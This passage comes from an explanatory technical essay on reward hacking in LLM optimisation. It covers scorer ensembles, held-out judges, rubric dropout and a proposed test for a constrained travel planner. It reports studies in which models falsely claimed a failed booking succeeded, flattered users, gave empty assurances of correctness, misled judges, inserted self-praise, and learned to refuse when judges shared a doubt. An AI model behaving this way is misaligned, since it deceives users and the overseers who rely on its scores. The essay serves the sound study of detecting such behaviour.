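If the company assigned users to the two models at random, the samples are too large for chance to explain the gap. The first rate more than doubled, and the second rose by 72 per cent. The gain may therefore have come partly from more plans meeting the constraints and partly from travellers liking those plans better.

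The two models in the test, however, differed in size, training and perhaps speed. The test therefore supports the company's decision to switch but does not show how much the rule-only reward contributed.

Acceptance is also a proxy, because travellers accept an itinerary before taking the trip and may do so because it reads well. The benchmark's planners are instructed to write a short recommendation that makes users feel the itinerary suits them. A persuasive recommendation could raise acceptance without improving the trip, although the company did not train the planner on acceptance and so gave it no direct incentive to persuade.

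In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on approval from simulated users. In one task, the model's booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

### A reward from user ratings

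OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A shorter OpenAI account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

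Automatic evaluations before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the chosen version won these trials because users came back more often. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

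Users' approval had influenced both the training of OpenAI's update and the decision to release it, so the user trial was likely to miss a fault that users rewarded. Trip.com kept acceptance out of its reward and also asked experts. OpenAI diagnosed the sycophancy after the event, and the update combined several changes, so its explanation does not establish how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

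## Tests of ensembles of scorers

Trip.com left language-model ratings out of its training reward so that its planner could not learn to exploit them. A developer who needs a learned score can train several scorers and combine their ratings. If the scorers make different mistakes, exploiting one scorer's mistakes does little to raise the ratings from the others.

### Three ways to combine scores

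The simplest rule for combining the scores is to take their mean. A second rule takes the lowest score. A third takes the mean and subtracts a penalty for disagreement, such as the standard deviation. The table applies the three rules to four invented itineraries.

| Itinerary | True value | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
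| B, exploits one scorer | 4 | 16, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 6.4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| C, excellent but unusual | 9 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 2 | 8.4 | 2 | 5.2 |
| D, exploits all five | 3 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

Taking the mean reduces the effect of an exploit but does not stop it. One scorer overrates B by 12 points, which raises the mean by 2.4, enough for B to beat A. The minimum stops any exploit that at least one scorer rates correctly, and the penalty stops exploits on which the scorers disagree. None of the three rules stops D. The minimum and the penalty also reject C in favour of A because a single scorer gives C a low score.

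*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* subtracts a multiple of the variance instead of the standard deviation. Doubling every score therefore doubles the mean but quadruples the penalty, so a developer has to retune the multiple whenever the scale changes. Offsets between scorers also cause problems, because Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between scores. If one scorer gives every Lisbon trip ten points less than the others do, the minimum is always that scorer's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoid this by adding a training term that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

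### The first experiments

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested the three rules on text, with a gold scorer in place of human judges. The experimenters trained five 44-million-parameter scorers from the same pretrained model on the same comparisons. Only the random seed differed, which changed the order of the data and the initial values of the final scoring layer. In one version, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

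In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of the average single scorer by about 30 per cent with clean labels and by up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. Ensembles that took the minimum score or penalised disagreement showed no overoptimisation with either kind of label, but those that took the mean did with noisy labels.

Percentage gains in gold score depend on where the score's zero is set, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the answer chosen by an ensemble had a higher gold score than a single scorer's choice on about 58 per cent of prompts, whether the ensemble used the mean (57.8 per cent) or the minimum (58.3 per cent). With scorers of 1.3 billion parameters, the ensemble's choice scored higher on 72 per cent of prompts using the mean and 74 per cent using the disagreement penalty.

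Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). With noisy labels, a single scorer needed a KL weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and this larger penalty noticeably lowered the final gold score. Ensembles of four scorers did better than ensembles of three, and a fifth scorer added little.

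Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion, using human preference data and a wider range of ensembles. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 scorers for each task and size.

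Within each size, the 25 scorers were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons but often chose different answers. When two of the largest scorers each picked the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, they picked the same one 43 per cent of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26 per cent if they did not.

The next table gives the percentage of prompts on which a larger T5 scorer rated the selected answer above one from the original language model. The selector, which corresponds to the planner, chose from 64 summaries or 32 dialogue replies.

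| Scorers and rule | Summaries, 220M scorers | Summaries, 3B scorers | Dialogue, 3B scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scorer | 68.5 | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 70.0 | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 72.1 | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 72.7 | 88.3 | 79.2 |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1 | 89.5 | 79.7 |

On summaries, ensembles of scorers with different pretraining gained more than twice as much as ensembles whose scorers differed only in fine-tuning. The cautious rules for combining scores beat the mean only with the smallest scorers.

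In reinforcement learning, stronger optimisation sometimes helped only when the scorers in the ensemble had been pretrained with different seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues weakened the KL penalty on the summary task from 0.03 to 0.01, using middle-sized scorers as the reward. A larger scorer's rating of the summaries fell from 1.51 to 1.43 when the reward came from a single scorer, and from 1.66 to 1.56 when it was the mean of five scorers with different fine-tuning seeds, but rose from 1.85 to 2.04 when it was the mean of five scorers with different pretraining seeds. With the smallest scorers, the rating fell in all three cases.

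Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less, including one network with several scoring heads, several sets of small add-on parameters, and a single scorer made by averaging the parameters of several scorers. The T5 results suggest that the members of such an ensemble are less diverse when they share a pretrained model.

### Exploits that every scorer rewarded

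Eisenstein and colleagues also found that about half of the trained models' dialogue answers became lists, although lists made up only about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the scorers rewarded factual accuracy, news summaries became short and vague and left out numbers. The ensembles prevented none of these changes because every member rewarded them.

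Scorers trained on similar data can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The scorer in the earlier example learned from mornings with one to three sights and gave a morning with nine sights 39 points, when its true value was −9. Five such scorers might fit slightly different lines that cross at two sights, with slopes between 3.8 and 4.2 points per sight. Their scores for nine sights would range from about 38 to 41. Taking the minimum score would still rank that morning far above one with four sights, and the disagreement penalty would be about a point.

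The two studies may therefore differ partly because they involve different kinds of error. Scorers with different seeds can fit randomly flipped labels differently, and combining the scorers removes some of the resulting noise. But every scorer, including a gold scorer, can learn a habit in human choices, such as a slight preference for longer summaries.

### How shared errors limit an ensemble

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) compare a model trained on the mean of n scorers with one trained on a perfect scorer. They prove that the gap in true value between the two models shrinks like 1/√n. Their proof assumes that the scorers are independent draws and correct on average. They leave systematic bias to future work.

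Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, drop the assumption of independence. Suppose J scorers each have an error variance of σ², and the errors of two scorers have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the mean error ē is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

Var(ē) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ² · [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J

Independent scorers would give σ²/J. The ensemble is therefore worth this many independent scorers:

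J_eff = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

When the correlation ρ between scorers is 0.5, the effective number of scorers, J_eff, is 5/3 (about 1.7) for five scorers, 1.8 for ten and 1.98 for a hundred. As the number of scorers J grows, J_eff approaches 1/ρ, so it cannot exceed 2 at this correlation.

The same formula shows how much extra search an ensemble can support. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the earlier bound on the largest error among N drafts becomes σ√(2 log N / J_eff). One scorer choosing from 16 drafts has the same bound as five scorers with a correlation of 0.5 choosing from about 100. Adding more scorers with that correlation cannot raise the number of drafts above 256 without raising the bound, whereas five independent scorers could choose from about a million.

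### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Write each scorer's error on a plan as c + uⱼ, where c is the part that all scorers share and uⱼ is scorer j's own part. If these parts are independent, then

Var(ē) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the variance of the J scores on one plan. The shared part c raises or lowers all the scores together, so it cancels out of the disagreement but remains in the mean. A large disagreement can be harmless, since averaging removes much of it, and a small one can accompany a serious error.

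More scores from the same ensemble would not reveal an error that all its scorers share. Suppose all five scorers give a crowded itinerary 8 points and a restful one 5. These scores could arise because travellers prefer the crowded trip by 3 points, or because they prefer the restful trip by 3 points and every scorer overrates the crowded one by 6 relative to it. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that adding any quantity to a plan's true value and subtracting it from every scorer's error leaves all the scores unchanged. To tell the cases apart, a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble or a justified assumption about how the errors arise.

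In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on grade-school maths problems. Four evaluators, one of them the model itself, estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and the reward was the average logarithm of those probabilities. Accuracy rose and then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The same thing had happened with a single evaluator. The model had learned to give empty assurances of correctness that most of the evaluators accepted. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) similarly reports that when judges share a doubt, the trained model learns to refuse, and that using a jury of judges does not prevent this.

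In a separate run with the model as its own evaluator, Rentschler and Roberts largely prevented the collapse by putting the true answer into 1 per cent of the evaluation prompts. This method relies on maths problems having known answers, and a travel planner's developer has no comparable answer key for how much someone will enjoy a trip.

If the reference score has an independent error η, subtracting the reference from each scorer's score adds −η to every measured error. This noise is indistinguishable from an error the scorers share, and it inflates the measured variance of their mean error by Var(η).

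Afrin and Shihab's correction uses two references whose errors η₁ and η₂ are independent of each other and of the scorers' errors. Measuring the mean error against each reference and taking the covariance gives

Cov(ē − η₁, ē − η₂) = Var(ē)

because all the other terms are zero. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, a single reference gave estimates of up to 1.63 as its noise increased, while two references gave 0.62 throughout.

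The independence condition is hard to meet because two related language models would probably share errors. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend references of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge. Using different model families is not enough to establish independence. Afrin and Shihab's two learned references, built on Llama and Mistral models, had a rank correlation of −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

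### An audit of 31 panels

Afrin and Shihab then tested ensembles on 320 grade-school maths problems, where a program can check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem. Afrin and Shihab formed all 31 possible panels of one to five from five reward models, three of which came from one family. They used 200 problems to fit the combination rules and estimate errors, and kept the other 120 for the final test.

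Score inflation is the amount by which the selected answer's score exceeds its quality, after removing offsets. Using five scorers instead of one reduced it by 0.107 (95 per cent interval 0.080 to 0.139), on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. But the share of problems where the selected answer was correct rose by only 2.8 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 5.8).

With all five scorers and 32 answers, the plain mean selected a correct answer on 10.0 per cent of the test problems. The minimum, the disagreement penalty and weights based on the scorers' error covariances each reached 10.8 per cent, one more problem out of 120. A method that models shared causes of error reached 9.2 per cent, and the single scorer that had looked best beforehand 7.5 per cent. None of these differences from the mean was statistically clear.

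Only 3 per cent of the answer-writing model's answers were correct, and even a perfect scorer could have found a correct answer on only about 37 per cent of the test problems. The rules might differ more with a stronger model or on another task. Afrin and Shihab also computed a guarantee on the remaining error, but with 80 problems for estimation it was too loose to rule out any amount of error. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

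In an earlier audit with more varied prompts, the same researchers found that four scorers were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The audit used a single held-out reward model as the reference, so noise in that model may have made the scorers look more alike than they were.

### Judges from different companies

Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority answer counted as correct.

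The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39 over 1,000 items. By the same formula, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could raise that to at most about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1 per cent of items. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02 per cent.

Choosing one judge per family did not help, because those seven judges counted as only 1.93 independent judges. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the three language datasets.

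Majority voting never clearly beat the best single judge. On a preference task closer to the scorer's job, the panel was right 92.7 per cent of the time and the best judge 95.5 per cent, although identifying that judge required knowing the correct answers. Kohli calculated the accuracy gap between the panel and nine independent judges of the same quality, and the stable weighting methods closed at most 11 per cent of it.

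Ambiguous sentences could explain part of the correlation between the judges' errors, since judges who disagree with a narrow human majority are counted as making the same error. But even on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. The tests used short classification tasks and models that newer ones have since surpassed. They also involved no search, so they measure how similar the judges' errors are on ordinary items, not on answers selected for a high score.

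### What an ensemble can do for a planner

Nobody has measured how strongly scorers' errors correlate on itineraries that a planner has optimised. The correlation is probably high if all the scorers are trained on the same comparisons, because the gaps in those comparisons and the labellers' habits affect them all. The cautious ensemble on robot tasks, whose five scorers were trained on the same labels, helped in some settings and failed in others. A developer could vary the pretrained models, the people who compare the trips and the planners that write them, but would still have to test whether this made the errors less correlated.

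That test should use only plans that pass the feasibility gate. Suppose V = 4z + q as before, where z is 1 for a feasible plan and 0 for an infeasible one, and the two are equally likely. Suppose also that five scorers ignore feasibility, so that Rⱼ = q + uⱼ, where the uⱼ are independent and each has a variance of 1. Each scorer's error is then uⱼ − 4z. Across all plans, the shared term 4z gives the errors a correlation of 0.8, so the five scorers are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Among feasible plans that term is constant, so the errors are uncorrelated and the scorers count as five independent ones. Errors can also be more correlated among feasible plans than across all plans, because scorers may judge obvious failures independently but all overrate affordable trips with glowing descriptions.

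An ensemble does not check facts or enforce constraints. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* includes sample answers to a request for the airport closest to Seattle. The answers produced by using the two cautious rules for combining scores, in either selection or training, all named Seattle-Tacoma but gave its distance as 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles. A map lookup would catch such errors however the developer combined the scores.

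Penalising disagreement among scorers can even make the planner choose an itinerary that violates a hard constraint. Suppose two itineraries each have a mean score of 8 before any penalties. One is within budget, and its scores have a standard deviation of 3. The other loses 1 point for exceeding the budget, but its scores have a standard deviation of only 0.5. With only the budget penalty, the itinerary within budget wins by 8 to 7. If the standard deviations are also subtracted, the over-budget itinerary wins by 6.5 to 5. A feasibility gate would prevent this.

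## Tests of held-out judges

An ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its scorers share, so developers usually check it against a held-out judge, often a stronger language model, that plays no part in search or training. The developer optimises the planner against a different judge, saves plans at several points and has both judges grade them. A gap between the judges' average scores that widens as optimisation continues is a warning sign. Zhou and colleagues' experiment cannot show such a trend, because its three reward models rated plans from only one search strength.

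### What the gap measures

Let V be the average true value of the plans at some point in training, T their average score from the training judge and H their average score from the held-out judge. Each score is the true value plus that judge's average error:

T = V + e_T and H = V + e_H

T − H = e_T − e_H

A held-out judge that is always five points too harsh adds five points to the gap between the two judges' scores, so the size of the gap at any one time is weak evidence of exploitation. A constant bias cannot make the gap grow. If it grows, the training judge's error has risen relative to the held-out judge's, as it would if the planner were exploiting the training judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to individual loopholes. It counts a loophole as exploited only when the share of wrong answers that use it and pass the judge has risen by at least five percentage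 points since the start of training, at two evaluations in a row.

The calculation assumes that both judges use the same scale. If an improvement earns two points from the training judge and one from the held-out judge, the gap widens even though the plans get better. A held-out score that falls while the training score rises is stronger evidence of reward hacking, because a constant bias in the held-out judge cannot make its score fall when the plans improve. However, the held-out judge's error may change as the plans change during training. A judge that scores long itineraries too low would mark down a planner that had learned to write longer and more useful ones.

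### Weak and strong training judges

Three studies from 2026 used this procedure, or a version of it, on models trained against rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one request. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. A rubric for the Lisbon trip might give three points for a free afternoon and one for directions from the airport.

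Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions and compared two training judges. They used a panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, only for evaluation. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with it on 92 per cent in both fields.

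With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members. This exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend.

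The exploitation rate can rise even if the model exploits nothing new, because once real improvement stops, the judge's random mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits. But random mistakes at a steady rate would not keep raising the training score. The model trained with the weak judge also got worse on a separate medical benchmark, HealthBench, where it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end.

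The weak judge gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited content the answer did not state, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. A travel judge with the first fault might credit a hotel as "quiet and near the station" because it is near the station. A stronger judge of the same type can therefore make fewer such errors without making them independent of the weaker judge's errors.

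### The same judges without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the panel to compare the original model with the medical model trained using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

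The rubrics explain much of this pattern. About 90 per cent of their weight was for including something, and less than 9 per cent was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A model could therefore raise its score by adding material.

Removing the rubric revealed a problem that a different judge using the same rubric had missed. A held-out judge that applies the training rubric can detect when the training judge wrongly credits a criterion, but not problems with qualities that the rubric omits. The rubric-free verdicts also come from language models, so they are not ground truth. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may share weaknesses with the training judges, and they trained each configuration only once.

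They also tested a warning signal that needs no outside judge. They showed the trained model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric from the prompt. The difference shrinks as the model learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. Within each run, this signal correlated with the panel's rubric score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The signal could help a developer decide when to stop training, but it follows the rubric, so it probably misses whatever the rubric leaves out.

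### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when a model begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a bias of their own to the reward:

training reward = rubric score + 0.5·b

Here b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a particular format. The gap between the training reward and the rubric score is exactly half the share of answers with the feature. The rubric score still contains the judge's natural biases, so it is a clean reference only for the planted bias.

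The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model once for each combination of two datasets and the four features. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus while the rubric score stalled or fell. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, so a short test would have missed the late cases.

On each dataset, the model exploited a feature earlier if that feature had appeared more often in good answers than in poor ones at the start of training. Praise for the answer itself was rarer in good answers than in poor ones, and took more than 450 steps to emerge on both datasets. If the same holds for travel planning, a planner will first overuse features that usually accompany good trips, such as famous sights. But the pattern comes from six runs with one small model.

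Training on medical questions without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the bonus for self-praise instead lowered it to 36.1. Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a language-model judge, sometimes failed to detect such damage. Among models trained on the other dataset, which tests instruction following, the self-praising model scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard and the model trained without a planted bias scored 8.5, although the self-praising model was worse at following instructions. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge gives higher scores for some of the learned habits.

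They also built a language-model agent that searched the training logs for the start of exploitation without seeing the clean score. It compared early and late answers to find a habit that had spread, then narrowed down when that habit began. Across the six runs, its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. A developer can therefore learn a lot by reading itineraries from different stages of training side by side, although real planners may exploit several biases at once.

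### Making a rubric harder to exploit

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the two-judge procedure to test a remedy. Every 20 steps, the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to questions from outside the training set. Grading every training answer with the held-out judge would have been impractical because it cost about 20 times as much as the training judge.

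Yang and colleagues tracked the held-out score, the gap between the judges, the share of criteria that only the training judge accepted, and the full-rubric reward on the training task. The last measure helps to rule out a remedy that merely slows learning. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The held-out score then fell from its peak of 31.2 per cent while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent, and the gap widened from 29 points to as much as 44. In science, the held-out score fell about 22 points from its peak.

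The remedy removes a random subset of criteria from the reward at each training step. All the answers to one prompt face the same subset in that step, so their scores remain comparable, and evaluation always uses the full rubric. Let aₖ be the weighted amount by which an answer beats the other answers on criterion k, and f the chance of dropping each criterion. The answer's total advantage then has

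mean = (1 − f) · Σₖ aₖ

variance = f(1 − f) · Σₖ aₖ²

Dropout shrinks every answer's mean score by the same factor, so it preserves their average order. The variance of an answer's lead depends on how concentrated that lead is in a few criteria. Suppose two itineraries each lead by 1 point, one through a single criterion and the other by 0.1 on each of ten criteria. When f is one half, the standard deviation of the lead is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. This noise may slow the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion more than it slows broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

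For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping about half the criteria raised the average held-out score late in training by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. On the medical task, dropping 60 per cent was worse than dropping none, as was a method that gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together improved the results further. If three criteria all reward local tips, independent dropout at 50 per cent removes all three only one time in eight, while joint dropout removes them half the time.

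Dropout mainly slowed the decline and did not raise the peak much. In science, the ordinary model peaked at 67.5 per cent, while the model trained with dropout averaged 57.4 per cent between steps 400 and 600. A developer who could use the held-out judge would have done better to stop ordinary training near its peak than to continue with dropout. For a travel planner, dropout should apply only to quality criteria, because the reward would not penalise overspending in any step where the budget criterion was dropped.

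### Checks that are not language models

Some tasks allow a held-out check that does not rely on a language model's opinion. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to operate a computer through its screen, which requires a sequence of actions. A reward model judged each attempt during training, and programs from the OSWorld benchmark tested whether the same attempt had succeeded. The table shows the results for one model over 75 training steps, in percentage points averaged over three groups of tasks.

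| Reward model | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise under the programs | Unconfirmed rise | Gap at start | Gap at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | 17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

CUAJudge was stricter than the programs at first and more lenient by the end, so the two pass rates must have been equal at some point. A developer who compared them only then would have seen no problem. OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise but also produced little confirmed improvement, so a small gap is not enough to recommend a reward model.

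The programs make mistakes. On another benchmark, people re-examined 71 attempts on which the programs and a language-model judge disagreed. They did not know which verdict was which, and they sided with the language model on 48, so some of the unconfirmed rise may be real. The comparison also favours SeekJudge, because Wan and colleagues fitted the last stage of its scoring to about 1,000 attempts that the programs had labelled. When they trained the model directly on the programs' verdicts, the unconfirmed rise was zero by definition, so the comparison could not have detected exploitation of the programs.

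In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on maths problems with known answers, against judges that did not see those answers. In one case, the share of answers to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 25 per cent. Within a model family, larger judges accepted fewer additional wrong answers, but judges of similar size from different families varied widely, so a developer cannot infer from size alone how well a judge will resist optimisation.

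A constraint checker can verify that a trip stays within budget and fits opening hours, but no program can confirm that a traveller would enjoy it.

### What a held-out judge misses

If both judges overrate an itinerary by the same amount, the error cancels from T − H. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained a small judge on the verdicts and written reasoning of a stronger one, then trained a language model against the small judge. Both judges' scores for the language model rose. The language model also won about 90 per cent of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, judged by a third model, GPT-4.1.

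Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of the answers and found that they had not improved. The model had learned to mislead the judges instead of doing what users asked. The stronger judge kept approving the answers even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the problem. When they trained the small judge on the stronger judge's verdicts but not its reasoning, the stronger judge's score did expose the hacking. A held-out judge that has taught the training judge is therefore not fully independent of it. Adding GPT-4.1 did not help because all three judges could be misled in the same way.

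A held-out judge also loses its independence if developers use it repeatedly to choose plans or versions of the planner. The optimiser's curse then applies to the held-out score too, so the version that ranks first will tend to look better than it is. Scoring that version on new requests can correct this error, but not a lasting bias in the judge. If developers keep changing the planner until the held-out score improves, the changes may favour plans that benefit from that bias.

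*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives two examples from systems that revise their own instructions. In the first, a judge was adjusted until it agreed with human labels 80 per cent of the time on 15 code directories, but it agreed only 51.9 per cent of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. In the second, an automatic optimiser found that a judge favoured certain keywords and added a standard preamble full of them to every explanation.

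### Choosing among plans for one request

A judge may agree well with a reference across many requests and still be poor at choosing among plans for a single request. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 chatbot prompts with four answers each. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 once Landesberg removed differences between prompts.

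The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt averages and the correlation within prompts:

r = √(B_S·B_O) · r_between + √(W_S·W_O) · r_within

B and W are the shares of variance between and within prompts, S denotes the judge's scores and O denotes the reference scores. Differences within prompts made up 26 per cent of the variance in the judge's scores and 19 per cent of the variance in the reference scores. The second term is therefore √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06. Nearly all of the 0.47 came from agreement about which prompts tended to get better answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

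Picking the highest-scored of four answers gave only 21 per cent of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have given. The judge picked the best answer 31.6 per cent of the time. One reason was that it used only about 20 different scores, so 67 per cent of comparisons between two answers to the same prompt were ties.

Adding a deliberately bad answer to each prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 without making the judge better at separating the original four answers. Infeasible itineraries could inflate a travel judge's correlation in the same way. In a pilot with 24 prompts, where one model wrote all the candidates, the overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge achieved only 2.2 per cent of the possible improvement. That setting is closer to best-of-N planning, although 24 prompts are too few for a precise estimate.

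Asking the judge to compare two answers directly, instead of scoring each separately, often helps. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison reduced ties from 60 to 4 per cent and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21 to 61 per cent. These figures include 500 easy pairs. In a stricter test with four candidates and a limited budget, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring.

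A judge with weak agreement within requests can still help compare two planners, because random errors average out over many requests, though errors that favour one planner's style do not. Landesberg studied a single selection with a fixed judge, so his results do not show how agreement changes as search gets stronger.

### A proposed test for a constrained planner

The following test is a proposal, not an established protocol. It combines parts of the designs above to check whether harder search gives travellers better trips when every trip obeys the rules.

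The developer first fixes the requests, the constraint checker and the search strengths. For best-of-N, the planner writes itineraries for each request until 64 have passed the checker. The developer then selects the itinerary with the highest learned score among the first 1, 4, 16 and 64 that passed. If one draft in ten passes, this takes about 640 drafts per request. If the planner cannot produce 64 feasible itineraries within a set limit, the developer reports the request separately and excludes it at every strength, because otherwise the results for stronger searches would include a larger share of easy requests. For a planner that revises its work or learns by reinforcement, the developer varies the number of revision rounds or the training checkpoint instead of the pool size.

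Someone then checks a sample of the selected itineraries against real prices and opening hours. If a larger share fails as search gets stronger, the planner is exploiting a gap in the constraint checker, and a preference comparison on those trips would be misleading.

A language model from a different family than the planner and the scorer, which should not have supplied the scorer's training labels, compares each selected itinerary with the first feasible one for the same request. It receives each pair in both orders, may declare a tie, and is asked only which trip this traveller would prefer, with no rubric. People who did not label the scorer's training data make the same comparison on a random subset of pairs, without knowing how the developer selected either plan. The developer could show them half of these pairs as plain timetables to test how much their choices depend on persuasive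 wording.

If the scorer was trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, its scores also predict how often people will prefer the selected plan to the first feasible one. Suppose stronger search raises the selected plan's average lead from one point to two. If the leads are similar across requests, the predicted win rate rises from about 73 to 88 per cent. If the win rate with human judges instead falls from 62 to 56 per cent, the search is exploiting the scorer, although its plans are still better than unselected ones. A win rate below 50 per cent would meet Laidlaw and colleagues' stricter definition of reward hacking. If the win rate rises with the language-model judge but falls with human judges, the language model probably shares some of the scorer's errors.

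Detecting a small decline takes many comparisons. When people choose directly between plans from a moderate and a strong search, about 780 comparisons without ties give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true split of 55 to 45. The developer should choose the two search strengths in advance or use new requests, because the apparent peak in the first results may be due to chance. Once the results have influenced the planner's design, testing the next version requires new requests and, ideally, new people to judge the plans.
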